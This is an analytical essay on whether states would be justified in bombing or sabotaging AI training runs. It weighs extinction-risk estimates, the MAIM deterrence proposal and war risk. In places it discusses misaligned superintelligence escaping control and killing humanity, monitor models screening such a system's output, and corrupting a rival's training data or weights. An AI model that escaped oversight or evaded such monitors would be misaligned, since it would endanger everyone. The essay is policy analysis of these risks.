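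RobertM doubted that such an innocent case would ever arise, and compared the builders to people who force others to play Russian roulette. RobertM argued that if the accepted risk of extinction is around 10%, others would be justified in stopping them, whatever benefit the builders hope to gain. In the discussion of the TIME article, Eth compared the situation to the treaty banning biological weapons, under which a country that never signed and openly defied the ban could still expect a response, perhaps a military one.

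The replies are right that a country doesn't acquire a right to endanger everyone by declining to sign a treaty. But the roulette comparison also applies to bombing a nuclear power, because the bombing would put people at risk without their consent. Brazilians and Nigerians would have no more say in the airstrike than in the training run, and a large nuclear war could kill many of them.

Critics often treat two objections as one. The first is that the strike adds too much danger for what it achieves. The second is that nobody is entitled to gamble with the lives of billions of people who have not agreed, even at good odds. If every government approved the strike in advance, the second objection would lose most of its force, but the first would be unaffected. If the strike added only a tiny risk of war and removed a large risk of extinction, only the second objection would remain.

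A defender could answer the second complaint by saying that people would agree if they understood their own interests. Suppose a strike adds a 2% risk of a war that would kill a quarter of humanity, and cuts the risk of extinction from 10% to 8%. The strike raises an average person's chance of dying in the war by half a percentage point and lowers their chance of being killed by AI by two points. Most people would accept that trade. But someone may believe that the training run has only a 0.1% chance of ending in extinction. If the strike still cuts that risk by a fifth, it removes 0.02 points of risk by their estimate and adds 25 times as much. That person has no reason to agree, and under the policy nobody would ask them. These figures are also averages, and people in the countries at war would bear far more of the war risk than others.

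States already impose nuclear risks on outsiders. In the same forum discussion, Devin Kalish mentioned Article 5 of the NATO treaty, under which members promise to defend one another. A global nuclear war would be worse than the conquest of one small member, but the alliance's supporters accept some risk of nuclear war because the promise helps prevent invasions. RobertM made a similar point about Western aid to Ukraine. If outsiders' lack of consent were enough to rule out running a nuclear risk, it would also rule out nuclear deterrence. Some people accept that conclusion, but few governments do.

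Kalish nevertheless thought that the complaint about authority deserved more attention. People can usually tell the police from the mafia because their country has an agreed way to pass laws, but there is no such procedure between countries. If NATO alone adopted the ban, would it have the authority to threaten China? If China joined, could NATO and China together threaten Russia? Kalish complained that Yudkowsky had not said how many countries would have to sign, or what share of the world's people they would have to represent. MIRI's later draft supplies a procedure, but only among its members, and the United States and China have the decisive votes at first.

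Kalish had no answer to these questions either and suspected that nobody has one. The objection from consent implies that a few frightened governments cannot justify a strike just by calculating that it is worth the risk. It does not rule out every strike, since allowing the training run also exposes people to a danger they never accepted. A ban adopted openly by states that represent most of humanity would largely meet the objection, unlike an attack by two or three powers on their own judgement.

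### The dispute over the survivors remark

Critics who accuse Yudkowsky of gambling with billions of lives often quote an answer he gave a few days after the TIME article. Someone on social media had asked him how many people were "allowed to die to prevent AGI". Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist who is now one of the movement's harshest critics, reproduced the answer in Truthdig's *'Before It's Too Late, Buddy'*. Yudkowsky replied that there should be enough survivors, living close enough together, to sustain the species with some margin, and that they should have a lasting supply of food. Humanity would then still have a chance of reaching the stars one day, he wrote.

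The quotation is genuine. Yudkowsky later deleted the post because he worried that people would take it as support for using nuclear weapons first, which he opposes.

Torres takes the remark literally. Estimates of the smallest population that could sustain itself range from about 150 to 40,000 people, so on this reading Yudkowsky would allow more than 8 billion people to die. Torres also sees little point in his insistence on conventional weapons if the result is a nuclear war anyway.

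The remark sets an upper limit on acceptable losses. It was not a prediction that the policy would kill 8 billion people, and Torres elsewhere cites a study in which about 3 billion would survive a war between the United States and Russia. Yudkowsky believed that the alternative was everyone's death, and on that belief it follows almost automatically that a war with some survivors is better than AI with none. Kalish, who called the post "quite bad", noted that this judgement does not even depend on the line about the stars. The critics are right, though, that Yudkowsky was asked about deaths rather than a risk of deaths, and that his answer accepts an actual catastrophe. A government less sure of the danger has no reason to adopt his limit.

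Torres compares his position to a thought experiment by the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström. The CIA tells the American president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. A president who gives enormous weight to future generations might conclude that it is right to kill everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons. If only people now alive are counted, the lunatic's threat amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, while the attack would kill more than 80 million people. The example is a serious warning against multiplying tiny probabilities by huge numbers of possible future people. It applies less to the case for bombing a data centre when the danger is 10% or more, because that case can be made without counting future people.

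### Critics who reject the premise

Some critics consider the AI threat imaginary. VICE objected in 2023 that nuclear weapons exist and have killed people, while murderous AI was hypothetical. It described the models of the day as "stochastic parrots", meaning programs that string words together without understanding them, and argued that it was absurd to expect one nuclear superpower to talk another out of AI research. AI has become far more capable since then, which weakens the objection about parrots more than the one about superpowers.

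Torres gave a fuller argument that year in Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*. Nobody had explained how an AI could kill every last person. Yudkowsky had suggested microscopic machines that would multiply in the air, settle in people's blood and kill everyone at the same moment, and Torres found this unbelievable. Believers can reply that a superintelligence would invent methods that look like magic to us. But once magic is allowed, Torres answered, anything might happen, including nothing bad. (Torres also likened the argument to Pascal's mugging, in which a thief uses an absurd but enormous threat to extract five dollars.)

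RobertM answered a similar complaint by arguing that the danger doesn't depend on any particular story, since something smarter than people would think of a better plan than people can. That is a fair reply to a demand for details, but it doesn't show that a better plan exists or that the AI would want to carry it out.

Reviewers of Yudkowsky and Soares's book raised the same doubts in 2025. A review in Reason called its thesis an extraordinary claim that rested on a series of thought experiments. In *The end is nigh*, a review for The Spectator, Ball (2025) agreed that AI had advanced faster than expected and that nobody fully understood how the models worked. But he thought the book skipped the essential step of showing why every safeguard would fail. He added that its remedy had a huge chance of starting a thermonuclear war, "saving AI the job". The remedy also required the superpowers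 to trust one another, and he doubted that China would stand by while the United States attacked North Korea over AI research.

Stanford scholars warn in CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* that treating AI like a sudden nuclear attack may bring back the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous. UnHerd's *What the tech giants aren't telling us* (2025) takes the opposite view, arguing that bombing a treaty-breaker's data centres is not an overreaction for anyone who accepts the premise. It points to the American bombing of Iran's nuclear facilities, a precedent MIRI also cites.

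Torres has since moved somewhat closer to Yudkowsky's view. In Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, a 2025 review of the book, Torres agreed that a superintelligence nobody could control would probably kill everyone, but thought such a system was still a long way off. Torres still attacked Yudkowsky and Soares for being willing to risk billions of deaths, and accused them of wanting to save humanity only so that digital beings could one day replace it. Yudkowsky and Soares want to halt superintelligence until someone learns to build it safely, but Torres doubts that anyone ever will and wants a permanent ban. That would give nuclear-armed states even more time to defy the ban, and Torres does not say what the rest of the world should do if one did.

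## The national-security case for strikes on a rival's AI programme

Yudkowsky and his critics argue about a danger to everyone, including the state training the AI. National-security strategists add a danger mainly to that state's rivals. The state might use an obedient superintelligence to dominate every other country. A rival government could therefore want to bomb the data centre even if it thought alignment was easy.

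### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) made the best-known version of this case in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds, which should deter it from trying.

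The main worry behind the case for strikes is that a state will try to start an intelligence explosion. AI that can do AI research builds better AI, which does the research faster still, until a lead of a few months becomes too large for anyone to close. If the leading state keeps control of the result, it might be able to take away its rivals' nuclear deterrent by finding their missile submarines and mobile launchers or by building a missile defence without gaps. If it loses control, the AI threatens its rivals' people along with its own. Rivals therefore have a reason to interfere whichever outcome is more likely.

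The national-security argument can persuade more governments than Yudkowsky's, which works only on those that share his fear of misalignment. A Chinese leader who thinks rogue AI is science fiction may still believe that the United States would use an obedient superintelligence to overthrow the Communist Party.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of escalating responses. Spies first find out what the rival is building. If it looks threatening, agents or hackers can secretly corrupt the training data or the half-trained weights. Training runs often go wrong without sabotage, so the owner may not suspect it. Open cyberattacks, for instance on a data centre's cooling system, come next, and physical attacks on the site or its power supply come last.

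Several measures are meant to keep states from escalating to the most extreme steps. Rivals would tell each other in advance which steps they might take, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a training run for the start of a general war. They would improve their hacking so that they seldom need bombs. They would build large data centres far from cities, as they once did with missile silos, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would allow inspections, so that nobody attacks a site that only runs chatbots for customers. They would stop chips from reaching reckless governments and terrorists, on whom deterrence might not work.

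Unlike MIRI's draft agreement, MAIM does not depend on a treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues think it already describes the position of great powers, whether they like it or not, because AI sites are easy to sabotage and states have reason to fear a rival's programme. Without a treaty, however, each state judges for itself when a rival has gone too far.

### American plans for Chinese data centres

By August 2026 the idea was being applied specifically to China. Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, wrote *Superpowers and AGI* for CNAS on the assumption that AGI is imminent or already exists. CNAS's summary of the paper lists loss of control as one of five ways AGI could change the balance between the United States and China, along with economic growth, influence over information, new weapons and political upheaval. One of the summary's nine recommendations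 is to rehearse the decision to intervene against a Chinese AGI project, but it does not mention airstrikes.

蕃新聞's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), an article on a Taiwanese news site, reports that the options in the full paper include military strikes on Chinese AI data centres, and that its author, Stokes, discussed the subject further at an online event in early September. Stokes said there that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence they would need before deciding on extreme measures. These ranged from diplomacy and espionage through cyberattacks to strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI, and Stokes acknowledged that strikes could lead to all-out war. Wilkins quotes the paper's passages on sabotage, including Stokes's argument that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". A French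 article, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, cites the paper's judgement that bombing would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to end in war.

In all these accounts, Stokes wants the government to prepare to decide whether to strike, but stops short of recommending a strike. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, still thought the idea extremely reckless. 蕃新聞 reports that he objected to risking war between two nuclear powers over what a data centre might one day be used for.

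Much of the paper's own analysis supports Hartung. According to its summary, building AGI would not automatically make either country dominant. The owner would still have to turn it into wealth and military power at a reasonable cost, and this might not always work. If that takes years, the United States would have time to reverse engineer or steal the technology, which Stokes also recommends preparing to do. The summary adds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding goal there that it is in Silicon Valley, and that its arrival may be neither sudden nor visible. An American president could then have to decide whether to bomb China without knowing if it had already built AGI.

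### Whether the threat would deter anyone

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, raised similar problems in a 2025 commentary on *Superintelligence Strategy*. They questioned whether threats to attack would be credible, whether states would know enough about their rivals' progress, and what exactly would trigger an attack. The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest on these points. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and a country that has just lost its cities has little left to lose by retaliating. A government considering bombing a data centre has incomplete evidence about a future danger and still has its cities to lose.

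Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into parts and puts a number on each. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, had argued in April 2025 with Peter Wildeford that mutual sabotage probably wouldn't work. The later analysis makes the United States the leader and China the saboteur, though the roles could be reversed, and asks whether three things would happen:

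1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. China responds with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months.
3. The United States backs down instead of risking a third world war.

Delaney gives the first step a 70% chance, and the second and third 60% each if the steps before them happen. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that all of them happen.

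The main reason to doubt China's fear is that its nuclear weapons may protect it even from a superintelligence. China can disconnect its missile control systems from every outside network, and an American attempt to disable the arsenal might still leave dozens of warheads ready to launch. China might also fail to anticipate the danger. Delaney notes that influential people there seem more sceptical than Americans that today's methods will lead to superintelligence.

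Even a frightened China might hold back because it expected fierce retaliation or hoped to catch up by stealing the model's weights. It would also have no obvious moment to act, because the United States could add chips and enlarge its training runs gradually without crossing a clear line. Delaney offers several replies, drawing partly on Hendrycks and his colleague Khoja's answer to their critics. One is that ambiguity can also deter. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, yet Russia would be bolder if it knew that no country ever would. Another is that a state that escalates gradually, starting with cyberattacks, shows its rival what it won't tolerate and leaves time to negotiate.

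These replies work better if AI advances slowly. NATO can see a jet on radar, but China might learn of a breakthrough in an American laboratory only months later. In an intelligence explosion, those months could be all the time China has to act, and a government that feared one might skip the lower rungs of the escalation ladder. MAIM is safest when each side has time to wait, but it is motivated by the fear that a rival will advance so fast that waiting is fatal.

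Delaney gives two reasons to expect Washington to back down: Americans care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, and China could offer to limit its own AI in return. But hawks might see any concession as weakness. Officials might also assume that China was bluffing, since many of its past "final warnings" came to little. Or the United States might continue training underground or across many sites.

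The 25% is the chance that the whole sequence happens and the United States gives way. The same numbers imply a 42% chance that China causes a six-month delay through sabotage (70% of 60%), and a 17% chance that it does so and the United States refuses to back down. Most of those refusals might end well short of nuclear war. Still, on Delaney's figures, the United States would refuse to back down in two in five cases of such serious sabotage, and the campaign could then go further than Hendrycks and colleagues would want. Delaney's list of possible Chinese actions goes beyond conventional missiles to small nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure and high-altitude nuclear explosions that would wreck electronics across the United States.

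Delaney separates the prediction that states will behave this way from the claim that they should. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible without a long pause may welcome sabotage, even with some bombing, because it slows everyone down. Someone who expects a nuclear winter (global cooling and crop failure caused by soot from burning cities) may prefer almost any alternative. To make MAIM work, the United States should leave its AI companies' security below the highest level, so that China can sabotage them by hacking rather than with missiles. To win the race, it should instead bury its data centres and promise severe retaliation. Few American politicians would defend the first policy in public, and the second gives China more reason to strike before the bunkers are finished.

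### Whether either superpower would attack

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that the United States or China would go to war over the other's AI. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and leaders with no experience of it will probably dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop the rival's programme, and they find it hard to imagine either government bombing a nuclear power for doing something that looks harmless. In support, they cite Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash's 2025 RAND working paper on preventive attack.

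Some analysts also doubt that AGI would bring enough military advantage to be worth a war. James Fearon, in an essay for RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that states could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* similarly argues that in conventional war, AGI would run into many of the same obstacles that already make decisive victory hard, especially between great powers. Preventive war over AGI should therefore be unlikely, but only to the extent that policymakers agree, because a leader who wrongly believed that a rival was about to become invincible would have the same motive to attack as one who was right.

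States have started preventive wars because they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues worry that a superpower might risk nuclear war to prevent this, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if the rival's AI was plainly undergoing an intelligence explosion. AI capabilities are also harder to measure than stocks of missiles or planes, so the two sides could disagree about who was ahead and both expect to win. An AI race would make the existing dispute over Taiwan more dangerous, because a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from there.

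Leaders who dismiss superintelligence as a fantasy will not bomb a rival's project to stop it, so their disbelief keeps the peace for now, but they will also take little care with their own projects. Persuading them that superintelligence is real could both improve safety and make war more likely. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to focus on safety and cooperation, and to avoid starting a race that China does not yet seem committed to.

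Racing to superintelligence for military advantage makes sense only if the winner can expect a decisive advantage and other governments understand this. But a rival that understands this has good reason to attack the leader before the leader wins. The leader is safe from attack only if its rivals don't see what is at stake or never find out about the project, and a project that needs hundreds of megawatts is hard to hide.

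### Supremacy in the break-even calculation

The break-even formula has so far counted only the danger of an AI catastrophe. To include a rival's supremacy, let s be the probability that the project, left alone, makes its owner dominant, and let L_S be the loss that this would mean for the attacking state. If a strike removes the same share r of both dangers, then

break-even war risk = r × (p × L_A + s × L_S) / L_N

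Suppose that the rival's project has a 50% chance of making it dominant, that a strike cuts that chance by a fifth, to 40%, and that a nuclear war would kill 2 billion people, as before. The table shows the result with no risk of extinction and with a 10% risk, which the strike also cuts by a fifth. These numbers are again illustrative.

| How bad the rival's supremacy would be, compared with the war | Supremacy alone | With a 10% danger of extinction as well |
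|---|---|---|
| A hundredth as bad | 0.1% | 8.1% |
| A tenth as bad | 1% | 9% |
| Equally bad | 10% | 18% |

To justify a 10% risk of nuclear war, a government that fears only its rival's supremacy must think that life under it would be as bad as 2 billion deaths. Some Cold War leaders talked as if they believed something like this. But a supremacy that leaves people alive can also end, and the attacker has to judge how bad it would be without knowing how the rival would behave.

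Governments may also count only their own citizens. If the war would kill half of a country's people, extinction would be only twice as bad as the war for that country, compared with four times as bad for the world. The break-even risk from the 10% danger of extinction then falls from 8% to 4%. A patriotic calculation therefore gives less weight to extinction and more to supremacy than an impartial one. For people in neither country, the supremacy term could be close to zero, because it may matter little to them which superpower dominates.

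The right-hand column also assumes that the strike reduces the danger of extinction. If the attacker keeps building a superintelligence that is just as likely to escape control, the strike does not reduce that danger, and the break-even figure drops back to the one in the middle column. A state that cites human survival as a reason for bombing its rival has a much stronger case if it has also stopped its own training.

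The attacker's motive also affects q, the added risk of war. A strike that prevents extinction protects the people of the country it hits as well. Their leaders may be furious, but they have some reason not to retaliate if they come to believe in the danger. A strike to prevent supremacy takes away an advantage that the target wanted and may hand it to the attacker. The target would then have reason to hit the attacker's data centres, both to stop it from winning and to discourage another strike. Suppose a strike by states that have halted their own training adds a 5% risk of nuclear war, while one by a competitor in the race adds 15%. If the danger of extinction is 10%, the 5% risk is below the halted states' break-even point of about 8%. The 15% risk is above the competitor's break-even point, even if the competitor thinks its rival's supremacy would be as bad as the war.

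One Chinese reaction to Stokes's remarks fits this pattern. 蕃新聞 reports that Hu Xijin, a former editor of the nationalist newspaper *Global Times*, wrote that China should treat an attack on its data centres as a declaration of war and respond by hitting American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific, as well as targets in the United States. He also called for a stronger nuclear arsenal, which he described as China's final card in any military confrontation with the Americans. Hu does not speak for the government, and he said his aim was to deter an attack, which gave him good reason to sound fierce. But he saw the proposal as an attempt to keep China weak, and a Chinese leader who agreed would have little reason to accept a strike quietly.

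Delaney expects Washington would react similarly if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own, and thinks a settlement would be much easier to reach if China offered to slow down too.

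## How likely an AI catastrophe is

The break-even formula depends on p, the risk from one particular training run, which hardly anyone has tried to estimate. Published estimates of the risk from AI as a whole range from well under 1% to near certainty, which is the view of Yudkowsky and Soares.

### Surveys and forecasts

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 who had recently published at leading AI venues. Nearly all of them answered one of three questions about extinction. The first was about the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. The second was only about disasters of this kind that result from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The median was 10% and the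 mean 19.4%. The third was the same as the first but with a limit of 100 years, and the median was 5% and the mean 14.4%.

The second set of answers should be no higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. Different people answered the two questions, but the most likely explanation is that naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine.

The choice between median and mean matters even more. In the first illustrative case, where a strike removes a fifth of the danger and a nuclear war would kill 2 billion people, the break-even war risk is four-fifths of p. That is 4% using the median answer to the first question and 13% using the mean. The median describes a typical researcher's view, but a government that had no idea which researcher was right, and gave each equal weight, should use the mean, which a pessimistic minority pulls up.

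Only 15% of the researchers who received the survey took part, and those who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates. They may have understood the problem better. Another survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that many AI experts have had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. It may also be that people who are already worried are more likely to read about the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard gave a median of around 50% on an adapted version of the first question, but they were not a random sample because they had chosen to attend an event about extinction.

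The Forecasting Research Institute sought more careful answers in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future. Participants had to write down their reasons, and could win money for accuracy and for persuading others. Hadshar reports that the median estimate among 29 AI specialists was a 3% chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. Among 88 superforecasters, the median was 0.38%.

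The institute now surveys a standing group of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In May and June 2026 it asked the panel how likely AI was to kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, a question the tournament had also asked. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives separate answers for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or beats the best people at mental and physical work.

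| Median chance that AI kills over 10% of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The panel's two rows can't be combined into one forecast without a probability of rapid progress, which the panel has not given. The institute once reported 23%, but corrected its report after readers pointed out that the question had asked for a prediction of how panellists would judge the matter. The correction appears in *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel.

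The panel's 10% estimate also includes catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity rather than everyone. The specialists of 2022 thought extinction was a quarter as likely as a catastrophe on that scale. If the same ratio holds for the panel's estimate, AI has a 2.5% chance of killing all 8 billion people and a 7.5% chance of killing fewer, perhaps 800 million. Expected deaths are then 260 million, compared with 800 million for a 10% chance of extinction, and the break-even war risk falls from 8% to 2.6%.

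The superforecasters also thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. If they are right about both, which threat is greater depends on which of these outcomes a government is trying to avoid.

### What people inside the companies say

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two of his colleagues publicly backed parts of his warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment work, put the chance that AI kills all humans "within the next decade" above 10%. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks,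 who leads another of its safety teams, wrote that developers have only methods that "nudge AIs towards better behavior", and that the more senior employees are more worried.

Hubinger's figure is high for such a short period, but not unusual among prominent people in the field. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists estimates of 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, and up to 20% from Elon Musk. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, sees a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Scher and colleagues also cite Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, who in 2023 put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20%. Amodei's and Bengio's wording could include a disaster that most people survive, so their estimates are not directly comparable with Hubinger's.

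Axios notes that "10%" inside a laboratory can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, which is a reason for caution about Hubinger's estimate. The number may mean little more than that the speaker takes the danger seriously and doesn't expect it to happen. Some observers suspected Hubinger of marketing, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and fear makes a product sound powerful. That is a weaker reason for caution, because such a warning is unlikely to reassure investors and he was repeating what people in the field had been saying for years.

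A statement by Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that month, is closer to what a government would need. He expects people to lose control permanently if anyone builds superintelligence "without more robust alignment", and said that most people could then die. The statement does not cover how likely anyone is to build such a system.

### The danger from one training run

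An overall estimate combines the danger from each training run with the chance that the run ever happens. A government deciding whether to bomb a site knows, or thinks it knows, that the run is happening. It may also know something about who is in charge and how ambitious the project is. This information can make p much higher or lower than the overall estimate.

Suppose AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction over the next decade. The table divides that risk among 31 possible training runs. The numbers are invented, and the last column again assumes that a strike cuts the risk from the run it hits by a fifth and that a nuclear war would kill 2 billion people.

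| Training runs | Chance that each takes place | Danger if it does (p) | Contribution to the 10% | Break-even war risk for a strike on one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 by American companies, soon | 100% | 0.1% | 1 point | 0.08% |
| 10 by American companies, later in the decade | 100% | 0.4% | 4 points | 0.32% |
| 10 by Chinese companies | 100% | 0.2% | 2 points | 0.16% |
| 1 rushed attempt at superintelligence by another state | 15% | 20% | 3 points | 16% |

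A government that used the overall estimate of 10% for every run would get a break-even war risk of 8% each time. That is a hundred times too high for the early American runs and half what it should be for the rushed attempt. It is too low for the rushed attempt because the overall estimate included an 85% chance that nobody would ever make that attempt, which no longer applies once somebody is making it.

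The real estimates have a similar structure. According to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*, Hubinger worries about superintelligence that arises when AI repeatedly improves itself, and he considers the risk from current models low. If there is an even chance of such a superintelligence within the decade, and nearly all of the danger comes from it, a 10% total implies a 20% danger once someone builds it. The expert panel also places most of this century's danger later, with only a tenth of it falling before the end of 2030 even if progress is rapid.

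The attacker's main problem is therefore finding out which kind of run it is looking at, which satellite pictures cannot show. Rendall and colleagues note that even when researchers can examine a system freely, their measurements of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. If spies think a run has a 10% chance of being the rushed attempt in the table and a 90% chance of resembling the Chinese ones, p is about 2.2% and the break-even war risk is about 1.7%. Better intelligence would move the break-even risk towards either 16% or almost zero.

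Kraus also suggests several safeguards that might stop a misaligned system from doing much harm. Cheaper AI models could check everything it writes for signs of malice, companies could make its weights harder to steal, and biological laboratories could tighten their security so that it could not start a pandemic. A state racing to finish training before it is bombed might have none of the safeguards that a careful developer might have in place, so the threat of a strike could itself raise p for the runs that go ahead.

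There is also a reason to adjust the published figures upwards. The formula needs the danger from a run that nobody interferes with, but Grace and colleagues did not tell respondents to assume that. Some may have given low answers because they expected governments to intervene in time. The organisers of the Harvard event added the word "unimpeded" to their question, which may partly explain why their audience's answers were so high.

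### Whether the probabilities mean anything

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who are sceptical of predictions of AI doom, argue that all such figures are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash because millions of people have driven similar cars, but there are no past cases of superintelligence to learn from. Engineers can sometimes calculate the risk of an accident that has never happened by using well-tested theories, but no such theory exists for how a superintelligence would behave. The figures therefore rest on personal judgement, which can't be checked against a record of past predictions as a weather forecaster's can, because nobody has a record of predicting extinctions.

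A good record on ordinary questions wouldn't help much either, because the usual ways of scoring forecasts barely penalize exaggerating small risks. One common method penalizes each forecast by the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of a hundred disasters whose real chance is one in 10,000, and none of them happens, the total penalty is 0.01. The penalty for answering "50%" to a single question is 0.25. A forecaster could therefore overstate the risk of every disaster a hundredfold and still rank among the best.

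People's estimates of such risks can also depend heavily on how the question is asked. In an experiment cited by Grace and colleagues, college graduates' estimates of extinction risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million between versions of the question. Those who saw examples of very unlikely events, with their odds, gave far lower estimates. In the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the institute guessed that experts and superforecasters would be less easily swayed. Another reader replied that an effect a thousand times weaker would still be enormous.

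The standard reply is that a government must act on some estimate of p, whether or not it writes one down. If a strike would add a 5% risk of nuclear war, then in the first illustrative case it is worth making if p is above 6.25%. A government that cares only about expected deaths and holds back is acting as if p were lower than that. Grace and colleagues make a milder version of the point when they write that everyone has to rely on educated guesses, and that AI researchers are among the people best placed to make them.

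This is correct, but it doesn't make the guesses any better. It shows only whether the government's behaviour implies a figure above or below 6.25%, and a government may hold back for other reasons, such as that the people the war would endanger haven't all consented to it. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest against a leader who tells the public that scientists have found a 10% risk of extinction and that bombing is therefore justified. Nobody has established that figure, though some scientists believe it, for reasons that outsiders can judge for themselves.

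If people who disagreed could reach a common figure through debate, that would be some reason to trust it. The tournament gave participants four months and offered bonuses for persuading others, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side significantly changed the other's views. They suspect that participants were looking to confirm what they already thought, since nobody would live to see their forecast for 2100 proved wrong. The people most worried about AI also overestimated how worried everybody else was.

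Some participants blamed the format. They argued in written threads with largely anonymous teammates, and one said feedback took so long that they had forgotten the question by the time it arrived. About half of the specialists dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The specialists were also an unusual group. Around 42% had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where fear of AI is common, but only 9% of the superforecasters had.

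The institute later tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed, in order to understand why they did. Although both groups had studied the same arguments, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. If those were estimates for a single training run, the break-even war risk would be 16% for the worried group and about 0.1% for the sceptics.

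By 2025 the institute could check 38 of the tournament's short-term questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the specialists. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists had given it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across all the questions checked, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accurate forecasters were no more or less worried about extinction than inaccurate ones.

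So there is no good way to choose between 3% and 0.38% on the forecasters' record alone. The result does weaken one argument for the lower number, that advanced AI is a long way off. It doesn't affect the others Hadshar lists, such as the difficulty of killing people in remote places, or the chance that AI would be as useful for defence as for attack.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

AI has advanced much faster in mathematics than researchers expected. In 2023, researchers in Grace and colleagues' survey thought AI would take 27 years to become able to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave only a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. In November 2026, mathematicians had an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven.

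In Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the fictional AI that destroys humanity can solve the Riemann hypothesis when its training ends. An AI has now proved the hypothesis and the rest of the story has not followed, though a few weeks is a short time to judge by. The proof does show that forecasts based on slow progress are out of date. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters raised their estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when told to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, and the specialists raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The 2026 panel's estimate of the danger was about five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress.

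Faster progress doesn't always make researchers more pessimistic, however. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which they gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, but their median estimate of the risk of extinction did not change. Many of them seem to treat when powerful AI will arrive and how much harm it would do as separate questions.

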